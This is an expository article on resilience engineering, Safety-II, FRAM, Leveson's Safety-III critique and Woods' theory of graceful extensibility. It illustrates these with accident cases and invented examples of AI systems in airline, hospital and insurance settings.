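# Resilience engineering, Safety-II and graceful extensibility in AI safety

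## Where resilience engineering came from and what it means by resilience

Resilience engineering is a branch of safety science that studies how people, machines and organisations keep working when something happens that nobody planned for. It developed in the early 2000s among researchers who investigated accidents in spaceflight, aviation, nuclear power and medicine. Others have since applied it in hospitals, web companies and, more recently, work with AI. Much safety work starts from a list of known dangers and adds a barrier or a procedure for each one, whereas resilience engineers study what happens when a danger is not on the list.

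They ask because every organisation has limited money, time and staff, and its circumstances keep changing, so no set of plans, procedures and automated systems can cover everything that will come up. David Woods, a professor at Ohio State University and one of the field's founders, argues in *Resilience is a Verb* (2018) that organisations succeed anyway because somebody on the spot notices the gap and makes do. He calls these ordinary breakdowns SNAFUs, a term from American soldiers of the Second World War that politely stands for "situation normal, all fouled up". People who are good at catching SNAFUs make the work look easy, and managers further away often do not see it. When a surprise ends badly, the same managers tend to blame whoever departed from the plan and press for stricter compliance, which weakens the initiative that had been closing the gaps.

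Improving a system does not remove this problem and can make it worse. Woods cites a 2000 result by Carlson and Doyle that systems tuned to withstand the disturbances their designers expected become fragile to unexpected ones and to flaws in the design itself. Their average performance rises, but a larger proportion of their failures are large collapses. Woods calls this brittleness, a sudden collapse of performance when events push a system past its limits. The evidence for the human half of the argument comes mostly from case studies of emergency departments, space mission control and teams that repair internet outages. Such studies can show how people close gaps, but not how often they close gaps rather than open them.

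### NASA's failures and the loss of Columbia

The field's history begins at NASA. In 1999 the agency lost three space exploration missions under its "faster, better, cheaper" policy. Woods connects those losses to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in lecture slides also titled *Resilience is a Verb*.

Columbia launched on 16 January 2003. About 81.7 seconds into the flight, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank. According to a NASA case study (2011), the piece was 21 to 27 inches long and 12 to 18 inches wide, and was moving at more than 400 miles per hour relative to the shuttle when it struck the underside of the left wing, near the panels that protect the wing's edge from heat. On 1 February, as Columbia re-entered the atmosphere, hot gas entered the wing through the damage. The shuttle broke apart and all seven astronauts died.

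NASA had known about the strike for most of those two weeks. Analysts confirmed it from launch film and emailed a report with video clips around the agency and its contractors. Engineers and managers then made three requests for pictures of the wing in orbit, but got none. The accident investigators, in an account carried by Spaceflight Now, counted at least eight further missed opportunities to discover the damage. Managers believed that foam could not hurt the shuttle, so they treated the strike as a repair to schedule between flights. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that this belief and the need to keep to schedule outweighed the engineers' concerns. Managers had a deadline for completing a section of the International Space Station, which had also encouraged them to keep flying after a significant foam strike on another mission a few months earlier.

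Foam strikes were familiar and the data were available, but the managers misunderstood what foam could do. In an interview with Increment, *Dr. David D. Woods* (2021), Woods calls this kind of event "model surprise" and distinguishes it from rarity. A flood can be rare and still fit everyone's understanding of floods, whereas a model surprise shows that the understanding itself is wrong. People under pressure tend to explain away the evidence of this until it is overwhelming.

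The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that management practices were "as much a cause of the accident" as the foam. Its chairman, Hal Gehman, told PBS that years of reorganisation at NASA had put the emphasis on cost and schedule. The board warned that when an inquiry ends with a broken part and a careless individual, people fix the part, retrain the individual and wrongly believe that they have solved the problem.

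Woods advised the board on decision-making, and within days of its report he warned readers about hindsight bias (Ohio State University, *"Hindsight Bias" Could Hide Real Lessons Of Columbia Accident Report, Expert Says*, 2003). Once people know the outcome of an accident, the danger looks more obvious than it did to those involved. This caution also applies when the field uses Columbia as its standard example, because the people who counted eight missed opportunities already knew where the damage was.

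In October 2003 Woods made the argument to a U.S. Senate committee. He pointed out that a March 2000 report on the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter had described the same pattern, in which pressure to produce led managers to accept riskier and riskier decisions. NASA's response had been slow and weak. Woods then defined resilience engineering as monitoring an organisation's decisions for gaps that could let it drift towards failure without noticing. An organisation good at this would detect rising risk while production pressure was high, have the authority to spend more on safety when it seemed least affordable, and know where to spend it. Woods also said that safety offices lose influence because they raise questions that halt production, but have no help to offer, only "an empty gun", when engineers ask them how to answer those questions.

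### The symposium and the 2006 book

A year later, in October 2004, fourteen researchers met in Söderköping, Sweden. *Resilience Engineering for Sociotechnical Safety Management* (Patriarca, 2021) treats this meeting as the point where a loose consensus became a structured field. Sweden's civil aviation authority and nuclear power inspectorate sponsored it, according to a review titled *Resilience Engineering* (Evans, 2006). The meeting's 21 papers became the 2006 book *Resilience Engineering: Concepts and Precepts*, edited by Woods, Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, and MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson.

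In the book's *Prologue*, Woods and Hollnagel argue that hindsight has dominated efforts to improve safety because organisations act on the accident they have just had. The book proposed instead to study what lets an organisation cope before the next accident happens. But when Herrera, Praetorius and colleagues (2025) reviewed two decades of the field in *Resilience Engineering*, they found that its methods still mostly analyse events after they have happened.

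The book also claims that "failure is the flip side of success". In *Resilience Engineering*, an essay on the field's origins, Hollnagel explains that this means things go wrong in more or less the same way as they go right. An imaginary hospital ward illustrates the three terms that express this idea.

Resilience engineering distinguishes work-as-imagined, the job as procedures and designers describe it, from work-as-done, the job as people actually carry it out. For example, a hospital ward's written procedure requires a nurse to fetch, check and give each patient's medicines separately, scanning the patient's wristband every time. One evening, two colleagues are off sick and the scanner has a flat battery, so the nurse collects medicines for two neighbouring patients in one trip and reads the names off their wristbands. The following evening is quieter, and the nurse follows the procedure.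 Performance variability means ordinary differences like these between one occasion and the next.

On most busy evenings the shortcut is why patients get their medicines on time. But one evening the pharmacy has changed supplier, two drugs arrive in nearly identical boxes, and the two neighbours have similar surnames. The nurse takes the usual shortcut and a patient gets the wrong drug. No component failed, and each circumstance was ordinary on its own. Hollnagel (2010) accepts that many accidents come from a failed component, but says that many others, like this one, come from unexpected combinations of performance variability. An investigator who examines only the bad evening will find a broken rule and recommend enforcing it. But the shortcut broke the same rule on all the good evenings, and strict enforcement would have delayed patients' medicines on each of them.

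The ward example shows only that an investigator has to find out what an adjustment does on ordinary days before deciding whether to forbid it, not that every shortcut is wise. Herrera and colleagues repeat a warning from Sidney Dekker, another of the field's early figures, against assuming that local adaptations promote safety. Fishing crews, for instance, defend their flexibility because they accept danger.

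### How the editors parted

The three editors' work later diverged. Hollnagel broadened his definition of resilience with each book. In 2006 it was an organisation's ability to "maintain or regain a dynamically stable state" after a major mishap or under continuous stress. By 2010 it was the ability to sustain required operations under both expected and unexpected conditions, and he later added the ability to seize opportunities. He also developed Safety-II, which defines safety as many things going right, and now wants to detach resilience from safety altogether and study how systems perform in general. Woods built a theory of what happens when events push a system beyond its normal range. Leveson broke with Hollnagel openly, and *Safety III* (Leveson, 2020) says that what he presents as conventional safety practice has little or no resemblance to anything safety engineers have done for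 at least 70 years.

Herrera and colleagues describe resilience engineering as a set of separate, often unconnected lines of inquiry. Someone who cites "resilience engineering" to support a design may therefore be drawing on Hollnagel's interest in everyday success or Woods' interest in surprise, and these can lead people to spend money on different things.

### Four things people mean by resilience

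The word "resilience" also caused trouble. By 2015 it had become "hyper-popular" (Woods, 2015, *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience engineering*), and people were using it for at least four different things: rebound, robustness, graceful extensibility and sustained adaptability. An invented example shows how they differ. An airline runs a chat assistant, built on a language model, that answers questions about bookings, grants refunds under fixed rules and passes difficult cases to human agents.

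Rebound is the return to normal after a shock. For example, a faulty software update takes the assistant offline, engineers restore the previous version, and 40 minutes later it works as it did the day before. The airline can measure the recovery time, but that doesn't show what the engineers drew on to recover. Measuring recovery this way also assumes that the system should return to its previous state.

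Robustness is the ability to handle disturbances that somebody anticipated and designed for. For example, an airline keeps a backup server running so that traffic can move across in seconds when the main one fails. It also leaves its machines some spare capacity for the holiday rush. These practices work well for the failures the engineers had in mind, and Surfing Complexity's *Resilience*, a 2025 post on a software engineering blog, describes both as routine.

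Now suppose that a volcanic eruption closes the airspace, and the government announces overnight that stranded passengers have a special right to a refund. The assistant keeps answering fluently from the old rules and refuses refunds that the airline owes. All the servers are working, and switching to the backup wouldn't help because it runs the same model with the same rules. It helps to have an agent who notices three odd complaints within an hour and feels free to raise the alarm, and a manager with the authority to switch off refund answers at once. The sales desk can lend people who know enough to take over the conversations, and somebody can write a temporary rule by noon. The airline can respond this way without a plan for the event because it has people, slack and authority that it can redirect.

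That capacity is graceful extensibility. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2016) defines it as a system's ability to extend its capacity to adapt when surprises challenge its boundaries. The term combines two from software. Graceful degradation means losing some functions without losing all of them, as when the manager switches off refund answers and leaves the rest of the assistant running. Extensibility means being easy to add to, and the borrowed staff and the noon rule are additions. An organisation must have most of this capacity in place before a surprise occurs. Woods gives the example of shuttle mission control, where staff constantly rehearsed anomalies even though they expected the next real one to match none of those they had rehearsed. He told Increment that they were practising teamwork.

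Sustained adaptability is the ability to keep doing this over years, as conditions change. Suppose the airline handles the eruption well, and over the next five years the assistant takes on more of the routine cases, the airline employs fewer agents, and the average waiting time falls. Hardly any of the remaining agents have ever worked out a refund by hand. When the next surprise comes, the desk that lent its staff last time no longer exists. An airline with sustained adaptability would have kept some agents in practice and continued to study the surprises its staff handled well. It would have paid for both even in years without surprises, when the spending brought no visible financial return.

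Woods thinks resilience engineering should focus on the last two senses, and that calling robustness "resilience" misleads people. Others in the field have not consistently followed him. Hollnagel's 2006 definition is close to rebound, since it involves regaining a stable state. Evans, reviewing the book that year, defined resilience as "robustness to hazards", and in 2021 Patriarca wrote that the definitions in use mostly agreed on a quick return to normal operations. Still, Woods' narrower usage makes it easier to notice which risks remain. If an airline buys a second server and reports that its assistant is now resilient, it has protected itself against server failure, but under the broader usage nobody would notice that it is still unprepared for the eruption.

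A good track record would not reveal it either. In Woods' account, reliability is a record of the past and predicts the future only as far as the future resembles the past. The airline's assistant could have run for three years without an outage by the morning the refund rules changed.

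## Safety-II, the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off and FRAM

A long run without accidents is a poor guide to how a system will cope with something new, but Hollnagel thinks such runs are worth studying because they contain most of the evidence about how people get the work done. *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, a white paper on healthcare by Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015), illustrates this with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a safety department that investigates only failures will study one event in every 10,000 and ignore the rest. Hospitals fail much more often, harming up to 10% of inpatients by some estimates, but most of their care still goes right.

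Hollnagel calls the usual approach Safety-I and his alternative Safety-II.

| | Safety-I | Safety-II |
|---|---|---|
| Safety means that | as few things as possible go wrong | as many things as possible go right |
| Accidents happen because | a part, a procedure or a person fails | everyday adjustments combine in unexpected ways |
| People are | mostly a liability | a resource that makes the system flexible |
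| Variability in how people work is | harmful, so managers should prevent it | inevitable and useful, so managers should monitor and steer it |

Safety-I treats everything in a system as either working or broken. Hollnagel and colleagues accept this for machines but not for hospital wards, where nobody can specify the work completely. A doctor who read and applied a guideline of fifty or more pages for every patient with a headache would have almost no time to treat anyone. Staff therefore adjust what they do, and a manager who eliminates these adjustments will prevent good outcomes as well as bad ones.

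The white paper describes Safety-I and Safety-II as complementary views. Hospitals would still use Safety-I, since most harmful events are simple enough for staff to find the cause and fix it.

Hollnagel also lists four "potentials" that an organisation needs to perform well as conditions change: to respond to what is happening, to monitor what may soon matter, to learn from experience, and to anticipate what could happen further ahead. An organisation can have one without the others. For example, an emergency department may respond well to a surge of patients but learn nothing from it because staff have no time to discuss it. In an interview for PSNet, a US government website on patient safety (*In Conversation With… Erik Hollnagel, PhD*, 2019), Hollnagel describes a Swedish pilot in which staff met briefly every day to discuss their ordinary work. He expected the meetings to make staff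 more efficient and patients healthier, but only in the longer term, and he gave no figures.

### Why the same shortcut works and then fails

The efficiency-thoroughness trade-off, or ETTO, is Hollnagel's name for a choice that people and organisations make almost all the time. Any time and effort they spend on preparing a task they can't spend on doing it, and under pressure they usually give up some thoroughness. But Hollnagel told PSNet that people who want to be efficient later have to be thorough now. A case he described earlier in the interview fits this, although he told it to show that hospital IT has effects nobody anticipates. Danish health managers bought an expensive system, expecting doctors to dictate their own records, and dismissed nearly all the secretaries. The system didn't work as promised, and about two years later they had to hire many secretaries back.

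A shortcut saves time by replacing a check with an assumption. The ward nurse who collected two patients' medicines in one trip assumed that the boxes and the names would be easy to tell apart. This was true on most evenings, and the nurse worked the same way on the evening of the mistake.

Hollnagel and colleagues call such shortcuts approximate adjustments. People make them because they are short of time, so they also can't check how well the adjustments fit. As a result, the adjustments are usually good enough but never perfect.

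### FRAM step by step

Hollnagel designed the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, or FRAM, to trace how ordinary variations in several activities affect one another. The term "resonance" comes from physics, where small, well-timed pushes can build into a large swing.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours an assistant measures each patient's temperature, pulse and blood pressure, and enters them in the electronic record. Every hour, on the hour, the model reads the latest entries and gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. If a score reaches a threshold, an alarm sounds at the nurses' desk.

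The analysts first list the functions, meaning the activities that produce the outcome. The hospital's procedure contains five: measure, enter the data, set the threshold, calculate the score, and examine the patient. After some evenings on the ward, the analysts add a sixth. Nurses look through the list of scores every hour and visit anyone above 50, even if no alarm has sounded.

Next they describe each function by six aspects. The definitions below follow *Where the rubber meets the road* (Clay-Williams, Hounsgaard and Hollnagel, 2015), and the example function is "calculate the score".

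| Aspect | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it acts on | The latest measurements in the record |
| Output | What the function produces | A score, and an alarm if the score reaches the threshold |
| Precondition | What must be in place before it can begin | The patient has an electronic record |
| Resource | The people, equipment or materials it needs | The model and a working server |
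| Control | What regulates it | The alarm threshold |
| Time | Any time constraint | Once an hour, on the hour |

The third step is to describe how each function varies. Assistants enter measurements within minutes on a quiet shift but can take more than half an hour on a busy one. The hospital raised the threshold from 60 to 70 last month because nurses were getting too many false alarms. Nurses skip the list when they have a new patient to admit.

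The analysts then trace the couplings. Two functions are coupled when the output of one serves as an input, precondition, resource, control or time for the other. Late data entry therefore affects the score, and the score affects what the nurse sees on the list. Here is how these couplings could play out over one evening:

- At 21:45 an assistant measures a patient whose results would give a score of 65. Another patient needs her, so she doesn't enter them until 22:20.
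- At 22:00 the model still has only the measurements from 17:45, and gives a score of 40. The nurse looks through the list and sees nothing unusual.
- At 22:30 a new patient arrives, and the nurse starts to admit her.
- At 23:00 the model has the new measurements and gives a score of 65. The old threshold would have set off the alarm, but the new one doesn't. The nurse is still with the new patient and skips the list.
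- At 02:00, after the next round of measurements, the score is 85 and the alarm sounds. The nurse could have seen the first warning four hours earlier.

No component failed. The model calculated correctly from the data it had, the threshold was the one the hospital had chosen, and both members of staff were looking after people who needed them. If the data had been on time, the threshold lower or the nurse free, he would have known by 23:00. Late data entry and a skipped list also tend to happen together, because a busy evening causes both.

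Finally, the analysts choose how to manage the variability. A colleague could take over the list whenever a nurse admits someone, and the hospital could track how long measurements wait before anyone enters them. FRAM also lets analysts look for variability worth strengthening. On most evenings the nurses' habit of reading the list made the higher threshold safe, but the managers who raised the threshold didn't know about the habit.

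FRAM gives the hospital a model of possible interactions but not their probabilities. Bos, Roorda and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing structured follow-up of neonatal and paediatric patients*, note that couplings represent possible relationships and don't refer to any particular situation. The hospital would have to use its records to count how often the three variations coincide. The model also depends on what the analysts happen to see and hear. If they had come only on evenings when nurses were too busy to read the list, they might have missed the sixth function.

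### What FRAM has shown in hospitals

Clay-Williams and colleagues used FRAM on two draft guidelines for intensive care units that both looked ready for use. The Danish guideline covered the transfer of patients to an ordinary ward, which had caused quarrels between the two departments. Clinicians from both departments spent an hour and a half building a model with nine functions. The guideline's main purpose was to make patients and relatives feel secure about the move, but none of the nine functions served that purpose. Several functions also depended on a short-notice meeting between a doctor and a nurse from each department, which the clinicians judged unrealistic.

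The Australian guideline set out when staff should accept or cancel planned surgery, depending on how full the unit was. It had 22 functions, and many of their outputs were not used by any other function. For instance, it had no function for telling surgeons when the unit had room for extra patients. Both units redesigned their guidelines before introducing them.

The study shows that FRAM can help clinicians find faults in a document while it is still easy to change. It does not report any effect on patients, and it had no comparison group that discussed the same drafts without FRAM. Clay-Williams and colleagues call FRAM "merely a tool" for the discussions, where the real work took place.

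Stabenow, Jurosch and colleagues (2026), in *Unwritten rules of healthcare assistance for robotic systems*, used FRAM at an even earlier stage, before the robot existed. They wanted to know how a robot could help change surgical dressings. At a Munich hospital, they observed 28 dressing changes, scanned the packaging of every item used, and logged each request, wait and handover by keystroke. They built a FRAM model from these records and then interviewed a senior physician, a hygiene expert and a medical student.

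Written instructions for wound care list steps such as disinfecting hands and removing the old dressing. The observations showed what else a good assistant does. Assistants rarely asked questions, and in many handovers they stood ready beside the person treating the wound and silently waited for them to reach out. Experienced assistants also needed fewer requests, because they knew which items to open once they knew the next stage. Stabenow and colleagues concluded that a robot should prepare items in groups and signal silently that it is ready. The interviewees wanted it to offer advice as suggestions, since patients would hear any correction and might lose trust in a clinician who ignored it. These design principles come from one hospital and two types of surgery, and the team has yet to test them on a robot.

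### Leveson's objections

Leveson wrote in 2020 that Safety-II was "a giant step backward", especially if it drew money away from methods that work. She returned to the argument in a 2026 paper on healthcare.

One of Leveson's complaints is that Safety-I is a straw man. Preventing accidents has been the main work of safety engineers for at least a century, and hospitals sterilise instruments without waiting for an outbreak. Engineers also don't see people mostly as a liability. Leveson points out that engineers keep people in systems to deal with the unexpected, and that the US aviation regulator is resisting airlines that want only one pilot in the cockpit.

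Leveson is persuasive about aviation. But her 2026 comparison says that standard safety engineering explains accidents as linear chains of failures starting from a root cause, which is much of what Hollnagel objects to. Hollnagel and colleagues were also writing about hospitals, where they say Safety-I dominates among policymakers, managers and regulators, while clinicians usually combine both approaches. They are less fair to Leveson's accident model, STAMP, which they list among methods that reason backwards from an accident to its causes, although it looks for faulty control and feedback and rejects the idea of a root cause. Lawton (2018), in *It Ain't What You Do (But the Way That You Do It)*, argues that poor practice in the name of Safety-I is no reason to dismiss the systems thinking behind it.

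Leveson also objects that "goes right" has no clear meaning. A chemical plant can meet its daily quota, which counts as going right, while releasing more poison into the surrounding area. Hollnagel and colleagues partly answer this by counting only "intended and acceptable outcomes" and by still calling a system unsafe if it causes harm. But they also write that safety rises with the number of acceptable outcomes, and by that measure a hospital that doubled both its operations and its surgical deaths would have become safer.

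Leveson's most important objection is that success makes people overconfident. Operators used the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, hundreds of times before a design flaw and a gradual change in how they worked led to a massive overdose. She also describes a real hospital case in which a nurse didn't give a patient a drug before surgery. The nurse had never given it in similar cases, and no harm had followed, but this operation was new to the hospital and required the drug. Nobody had told the nurse, the doctor was unsure whose job it was, and everyone assumed somebody else was giving it.

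Hollnagel's side can reply that counting successes is different from studying how people achieve them. The white paper, published before Leveson's critique, tells managers to stay alert to possible failure and to resist confirmation bias. Part of the difficulty is that "focusing on success" is ambiguous. On the podcast The Safety of Work, safety researcher Drew Rae said it could mean looking for warning signs in work that has gone well so far, or finding the mechanisms behind good results and encouraging them.

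In the drug case, a count of past operations would have suggested that leaving out the drug was harmless. Someone studying how those operations succeeded would have asked who decides whether a patient needs the drug and who gives it. They could have found that nobody had the job, and that this had been harmless only because no patient had needed the drug. This reply works only if somebody does the study in time. The hospital applied Leveson's methods after the problem had happened three times.

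### What 10,000 harmless uses can show

In *A risk science perspective on the discussion concerning Safety I, Safety II*, Aven (2022) observes that the literature on these approaches covers risk only to a limited degree. A short calculation shows how much evidence a count of successes provides.

Suppose a hospital has used its sepsis alert 10,000 times without harm. If each use has a probability p of causing harm, and the uses are independent, the probability of no harm in 10,000 uses is (1 − p)^10,000. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003, so the hospital can be 95% confident only that the harm rate is no higher than about 3 in 10,000. At that upper limit, a million uses would harm about 300 patients. A system with the failure rate in Hollnagel's illustration, 1 in 10,000, would complete 10,000 uses without harm about 37% of the time.

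Even this limit holds only if the uses are independent tests and conditions stay the same. If the model scores one patient every hour for a week, its 168 uses are far from independent. When the hospital raised its threshold from 60 to 70, it changed the alert, so the earlier record became much weaker evidence about the new system.

Leveson is therefore right that a count of successes is weak evidence against rare harm, but the calculation is not an argument against studying ordinary work. A few evenings on the ward could reveal that nurses rely on the list, which a count of harmless uses would not show, however high. Observation can also miss hazards. Someone watching the Therac-25's operators might have noticed that they had changed how they worked, but would not have seen the design flaw that made the change dangerous.

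### Safety-III

Leveson's alternative, which she calls Safety-III, starts from the losses that a system's stakeholders will not accept. Engineers then identify the hazards, which are the system states that can lead to those losses, and design the whole system to control them. That includes its managers, procedures and regulators as well as its equipment. An accident means these controls were inadequate, and investigators ask why.

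Engineers should eliminate a hazard if they can, make it rarer if they can't, and limit the harm as a last resort. Leveson gives the example of hospital tubes for drugs, oxygen and liquid food, which staff can connect wrongly if they all have the same fitting. Requiring staff to check the tubes reduces mistakes, but incompatible fittings make them impossible. This is a good answer to Hollnagel's claim that managers can't constrain variability without also losing good outcomes. Incompatible fittings cost more, but they prevent only connections that a nurse would never want to make.

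In the sepsis example, the hazard is that a patient gets worse while the list shows a reassuring score. Engineers could have the model alert the nurse whenever it finds only measurements more than four hours old. The nurse would then have learned at 22:00 that the 40 was out of date, and could have asked the assistant for the new figures. After using FRAM, the hospital had a colleague take over the list. It would do well to adopt both measures.

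Safety-III also leaves room for people to improvise, but only if designers have made it possible. Operators need information that shows something is wrong, an accurate picture of the situation while there is still time to act, and the means to act on it. When the tsunami flooded electrical equipment in the basement of the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, the trained operators lost their instruments and the power they needed to control the reactors, and they could not make up for that loss by adapting.

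Leveson credits this kind of engineering with aviation's very low accident rates. But much of that record comes from the older methods that Safety-III extends, and she describes the attempts to use it in healthcare as promising first steps. She also accepts that designers can't give people unlimited information or a control for every emergency. Better hazard analysis can widen the range of events people can handle, but some events will still fall outside it.

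## Graceful extensibility and how systems run out of room to adapt

Woods's 2018 theory of graceful extensibility concerns events that fall outside what an organisation has prepared for. Woods wants it to explain why some systems keep adapting for years while others adapt well at first and then collapse when some feature of their environment changes (Surfing Complexity, *Plus c'est la même chose, plus ça change*, 2021).

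Woods assumes that resources are always finite and that change never stops. Together, these assumptions mean that no plan can cover everything, so surprises will happen. Lorin Hochstein, the software engineer who writes Surfing Complexity, concedes in *There is no escape from the adaptive universe* that both assumptions sound banal, but he thinks engineers forget them whenever they promise to build a system right next time, because they will be short of time and staff then too.

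Woods uses "unit" to mean anything that adapts, such as a person, a team, a company or a piece of software. A unit's capacity for maneuver is how much of its range of responses is still available for future demands. A unit reaches saturation when current demands have used up that capacity.

### A review team reaches its limit

Suppose an insurance company uses AI agents to settle claims, and the agents refer doubtful cases to a team of ten people. The team can review 60 cases an hour and normally receives 45, so it has room for 15 more. After a model update, the agents start to refer 90 cases an hour, and the backlog grows by 30 cases an hour.

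The manager can borrow ten people from the telephone desk. They are less practised and review four cases an hour each, which adds 40. With their help the company reviews 100 cases an hour, 10 more than arrive. The backlog slowly shrinks, and the time it takes to clear depends on when they start.

| Help arrives after | Backlog by then | Time to clear it | Total waiting, all cases added together |
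|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 60 cases | 6 hours | 240 hours |
| 30 minutes | 15 cases | 90 minutes | 15 hours |

If help arrives four times as late, the backlog grows four times as large and lasts four times as long, so customers wait 16 times as long in total.

The first three of Woods' ten "proto-theorems", numbered S1 to S10, are about managing the risk of saturation. Under S1, every unit's capacity to adapt is finite, so every unit has a boundary. The review team's boundary is 60 cases an hour, although Woods adds that real units are uncertain where theirs is. Under S2, some events will fall outside the boundary, and a unit that can't respond to them is brittle, however well it performs on ordinary days. Better technology, including better AI, can move the boundary but, on Woods' assumptions, can't remove it.

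Under S3, every unit needs some way to extend its capacity when demand threatens to exhaust it. Hochstein gives an example in Oddly Influenced's *Resilience engineering with Lorin Hochstein*, a podcast interview. Corrupted data at Netflix forced engineers to redeploy a very large number of services, but their tools could redeploy only one at a time. They gathered in a room, listed the services in a shared spreadsheet and divided the work of contacting each service's owner. Nobody had planned this response, but Netflix already had the room and people who were used to handling incidents.

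### Why units depend on their neighbours

S4 to S6 concern networks of units. Under S4, no unit can have enough capacity to manage the risk of saturation on its own, so units have to coordinate. The insurance company could hire enough reviewers for 90 cases an hour, but half of that capacity would be idle on ordinary days, and the next update might raise the load to 120.

Under S5, neighbouring units can increase or reduce one another's capacity. The telephone desk increases the review team's capacity by lending it people. The engineers who run the agents could reduce that capacity if they responded to the faulty update by telling the agents to refer even more cases as a precaution.

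According to S6, each unit's pursuit of its own goals changes the pressures on other units, and so changes which of their own goals they put first. If senior managers judge the telephone desk only by how quickly it answers calls, its supervisor has a good reason not to lend ten people. Woods calls a willingness to lend anyway "reciprocity". One unit gives up some of its limited resources now and trusts the other to do the same when their positions are reversed. If the telephone desk lends the ten people, its customers will wait longer that morning.

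### What limits every unit

Woods groups S7 to S10 as ways of "outmaneuvering constraints". Under S7, a unit needs base capacity for ordinary demands and extended capacity for when it nears saturation, and spending on one leaves less for the other. If the company cuts the review team's capacity from 60 cases an hour to 50, the team can still handle the usual 45, and each case costs less. But when 90 cases arrive an hour, the team and its ten helpers can review only 90, so the backlog never shrinks. Extended capacity also costs money, because the telephone staff had to spend time away from their calls learning to review cases.

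Under S8, every unit is local, with its own position and responsibilities, and no position in the network is best for everything. Under S9, every point of view reveals some things and hides others, but people can partly overcome this by comparing views. For example, if a reviewer notices that the extra cases all involve water damage, and an engineer knows that the update changed how the agents read plumbers' invoices, they can find the fault faster together than either could alone.

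Under S10, a unit's understanding of its own and its neighbours' capacity is never quite accurate, so people have to keep correcting it. Woods expects the errors to be mostly optimistic. For instance, the company's figure of 60 an hour came from ordinary cases. If the new ones are harder, the backlog will grow faster than the manager calculated.

Woods's ten statements are proto-theorems because nobody has proved them. A proof needs exact definitions and stated assumptions, but Woods wrote the statements in ordinary language, and terms such as "boundary" and "pressure" have no general unit of measurement. The statements also don't all follow from his two assumptions. S1 follows almost directly from finite resources, but S5 also requires units that can affect one another, and S9 requires people who can exchange what they know. These extra premises are plausible, but they come from observing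 organisations. Moerman, Schraagen and colleagues (2021) note in *Graceful extensibility in asset management* that Woods suggested further empirical testing.

### Three patterns of breakdown

Woods describes three ways in which adaptation fails, and pairs each with a skill that makes it less likely.

Decompensation happens when problems grow faster than a unit can respond, until the unit has nothing left to respond with. In the insurance company, customers whose claims are late may start calling. The telephone desk gets busier and can now lend only seven people, who review 28 cases an hour. They and the team together review 88 an hour, so the backlog keeps growing despite the help.

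Anticipation is the skill that offsets decompensation. In slides on urban firefighting, Woods (2019) warns that a commander who waits until the need for more crews is definite will ask too late. Commanders therefore try to hold some crews in reserve. The review team's manager would have to ask for help within the first half hour, before knowing whether the surge will last. Sometimes ten people will leave their telephones unnecessarily, and if the company punishes the manager for this, the manager will wait longer before asking again.

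Units work at cross-purposes when each does what is sensible for its own job but makes things worse for the others. For example, fire crews can endanger one another with opposing hoses or cut off another crew's escape route. Units counter this through synchronisation, in which those at different levels keep adjusting their actions to one another. Woods wants people close to the work to act on their own initiative, but warns that undirected initiative leaves them working against each other, so each unit's freedom should have limits.

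The third pattern is getting stuck in outdated approaches. Hochstein describes an incident at Netflix in which servers had to resend an unusual amount of network data. A bug had caused Netflix's software to record a detailed trace of every request instead of the usual 0.1%, which overloaded the processors and left too little computing power for the networking software. Some engineers were convinced that the network was at fault and wanted to call in Amazon, which supplied it. Proactive learning counters this pattern. It means studying small surprises, including those that people handled well, and revising one's understanding before a large one. Woods' own example of failing to do this is the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

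### Putting a number on capacity for maneuver

Capacity for maneuver is easy to count when every case takes the same time. It is also easy to define for an aircraft's actuators, the devices that move its control surfaces, because each has a physical limit. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2019), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, calculate an actuator's remaining capacity as

1 − |u| / u_max

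where u is the current control input and u_max is the largest possible one. An actuator at 30% of its limit has 0.7 remaining, and a saturated one has 0.

They used this measure to decide when an autopilot should hand over to a person. Fifteen people, only one of them a pilot, sat at a desktop simulator and used a joystick to try to keep a marker on a moving target. The autopilot flew first. After 50 seconds, the simulated aircraft suddenly began to respond differently, and a sound told the person to take over. The sound came immediately after this change, 5.5 seconds after it, or 1.1 seconds after it, when the remaining capacity began to change unusually fast.

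To measure how rough each handover was, Eraslan and colleagues compared the tracking error in the ten seconds before the fault with the ten seconds after it. The error rose by 216 units with the late signal, 82 with the immediate one and 26 with the one based on capacity. But over the whole test, people who took over at once were about as accurate as those who followed the capacity signal. With a milder fault, which only three people tried, the timing made no clear difference to smoothness. The experiment therefore supports avoiding late handovers, but gives weaker evidence that remaining capacity is the best cue. Participants also didn't have to judge the capacity themselves, because the experimenters had calculated the signal's timing beforehand.

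When nobody took over from the autopilot, it had the most capacity left and the worst tracking error, because it wasn't using its actuators effectively. A review team that ignored half its cases would also appear to have plenty of spare capacity. Capacity for maneuver is therefore informative only alongside a measure of whether the work is getting done.

In *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, Woods (2025) proposes using capacity for maneuver to help networks of people and AI agents adapt before they saturate. He cites demonstrations from flight decks and critical digital services.

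### The Fyra train

Moerman and colleagues tested all ten proto-theorems against the history of the Fyra V250, a high-speed train for a new service between Amsterdam and Brussels. The manufacturer delivered the trains five years late, and passenger service began on 9 December 2012. On 17 January 2013 the operators withdrew every V250, after one had lost a base plate because of ice and others had kept breaking down. The operators had already cancelled the older service on the route and had no fallback ready.

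One researcher went through reports, memos and videos from a parliamentary inquiry, labelled 430 relevant items, and narrowed them to 176 that bore on the theory. Moerman and colleagues compared these items with 24 specific claims contained in the ten proto-theorems and found that 21 of the claims matched.

Many of the matches concern relations between organisations. The main contractor did not share everything it knew about defects, which fits S5. The Dutch government was the rail operator's only shareholder and wanted high financial returns but also demanded punctual trains, which fits S6. Contractors interpreted the standards for a new train-control system differently, so their equipment communicated poorly, which is consistent with S9. Managers started the service in winter despite known faults, which illustrates the optimism in S10.

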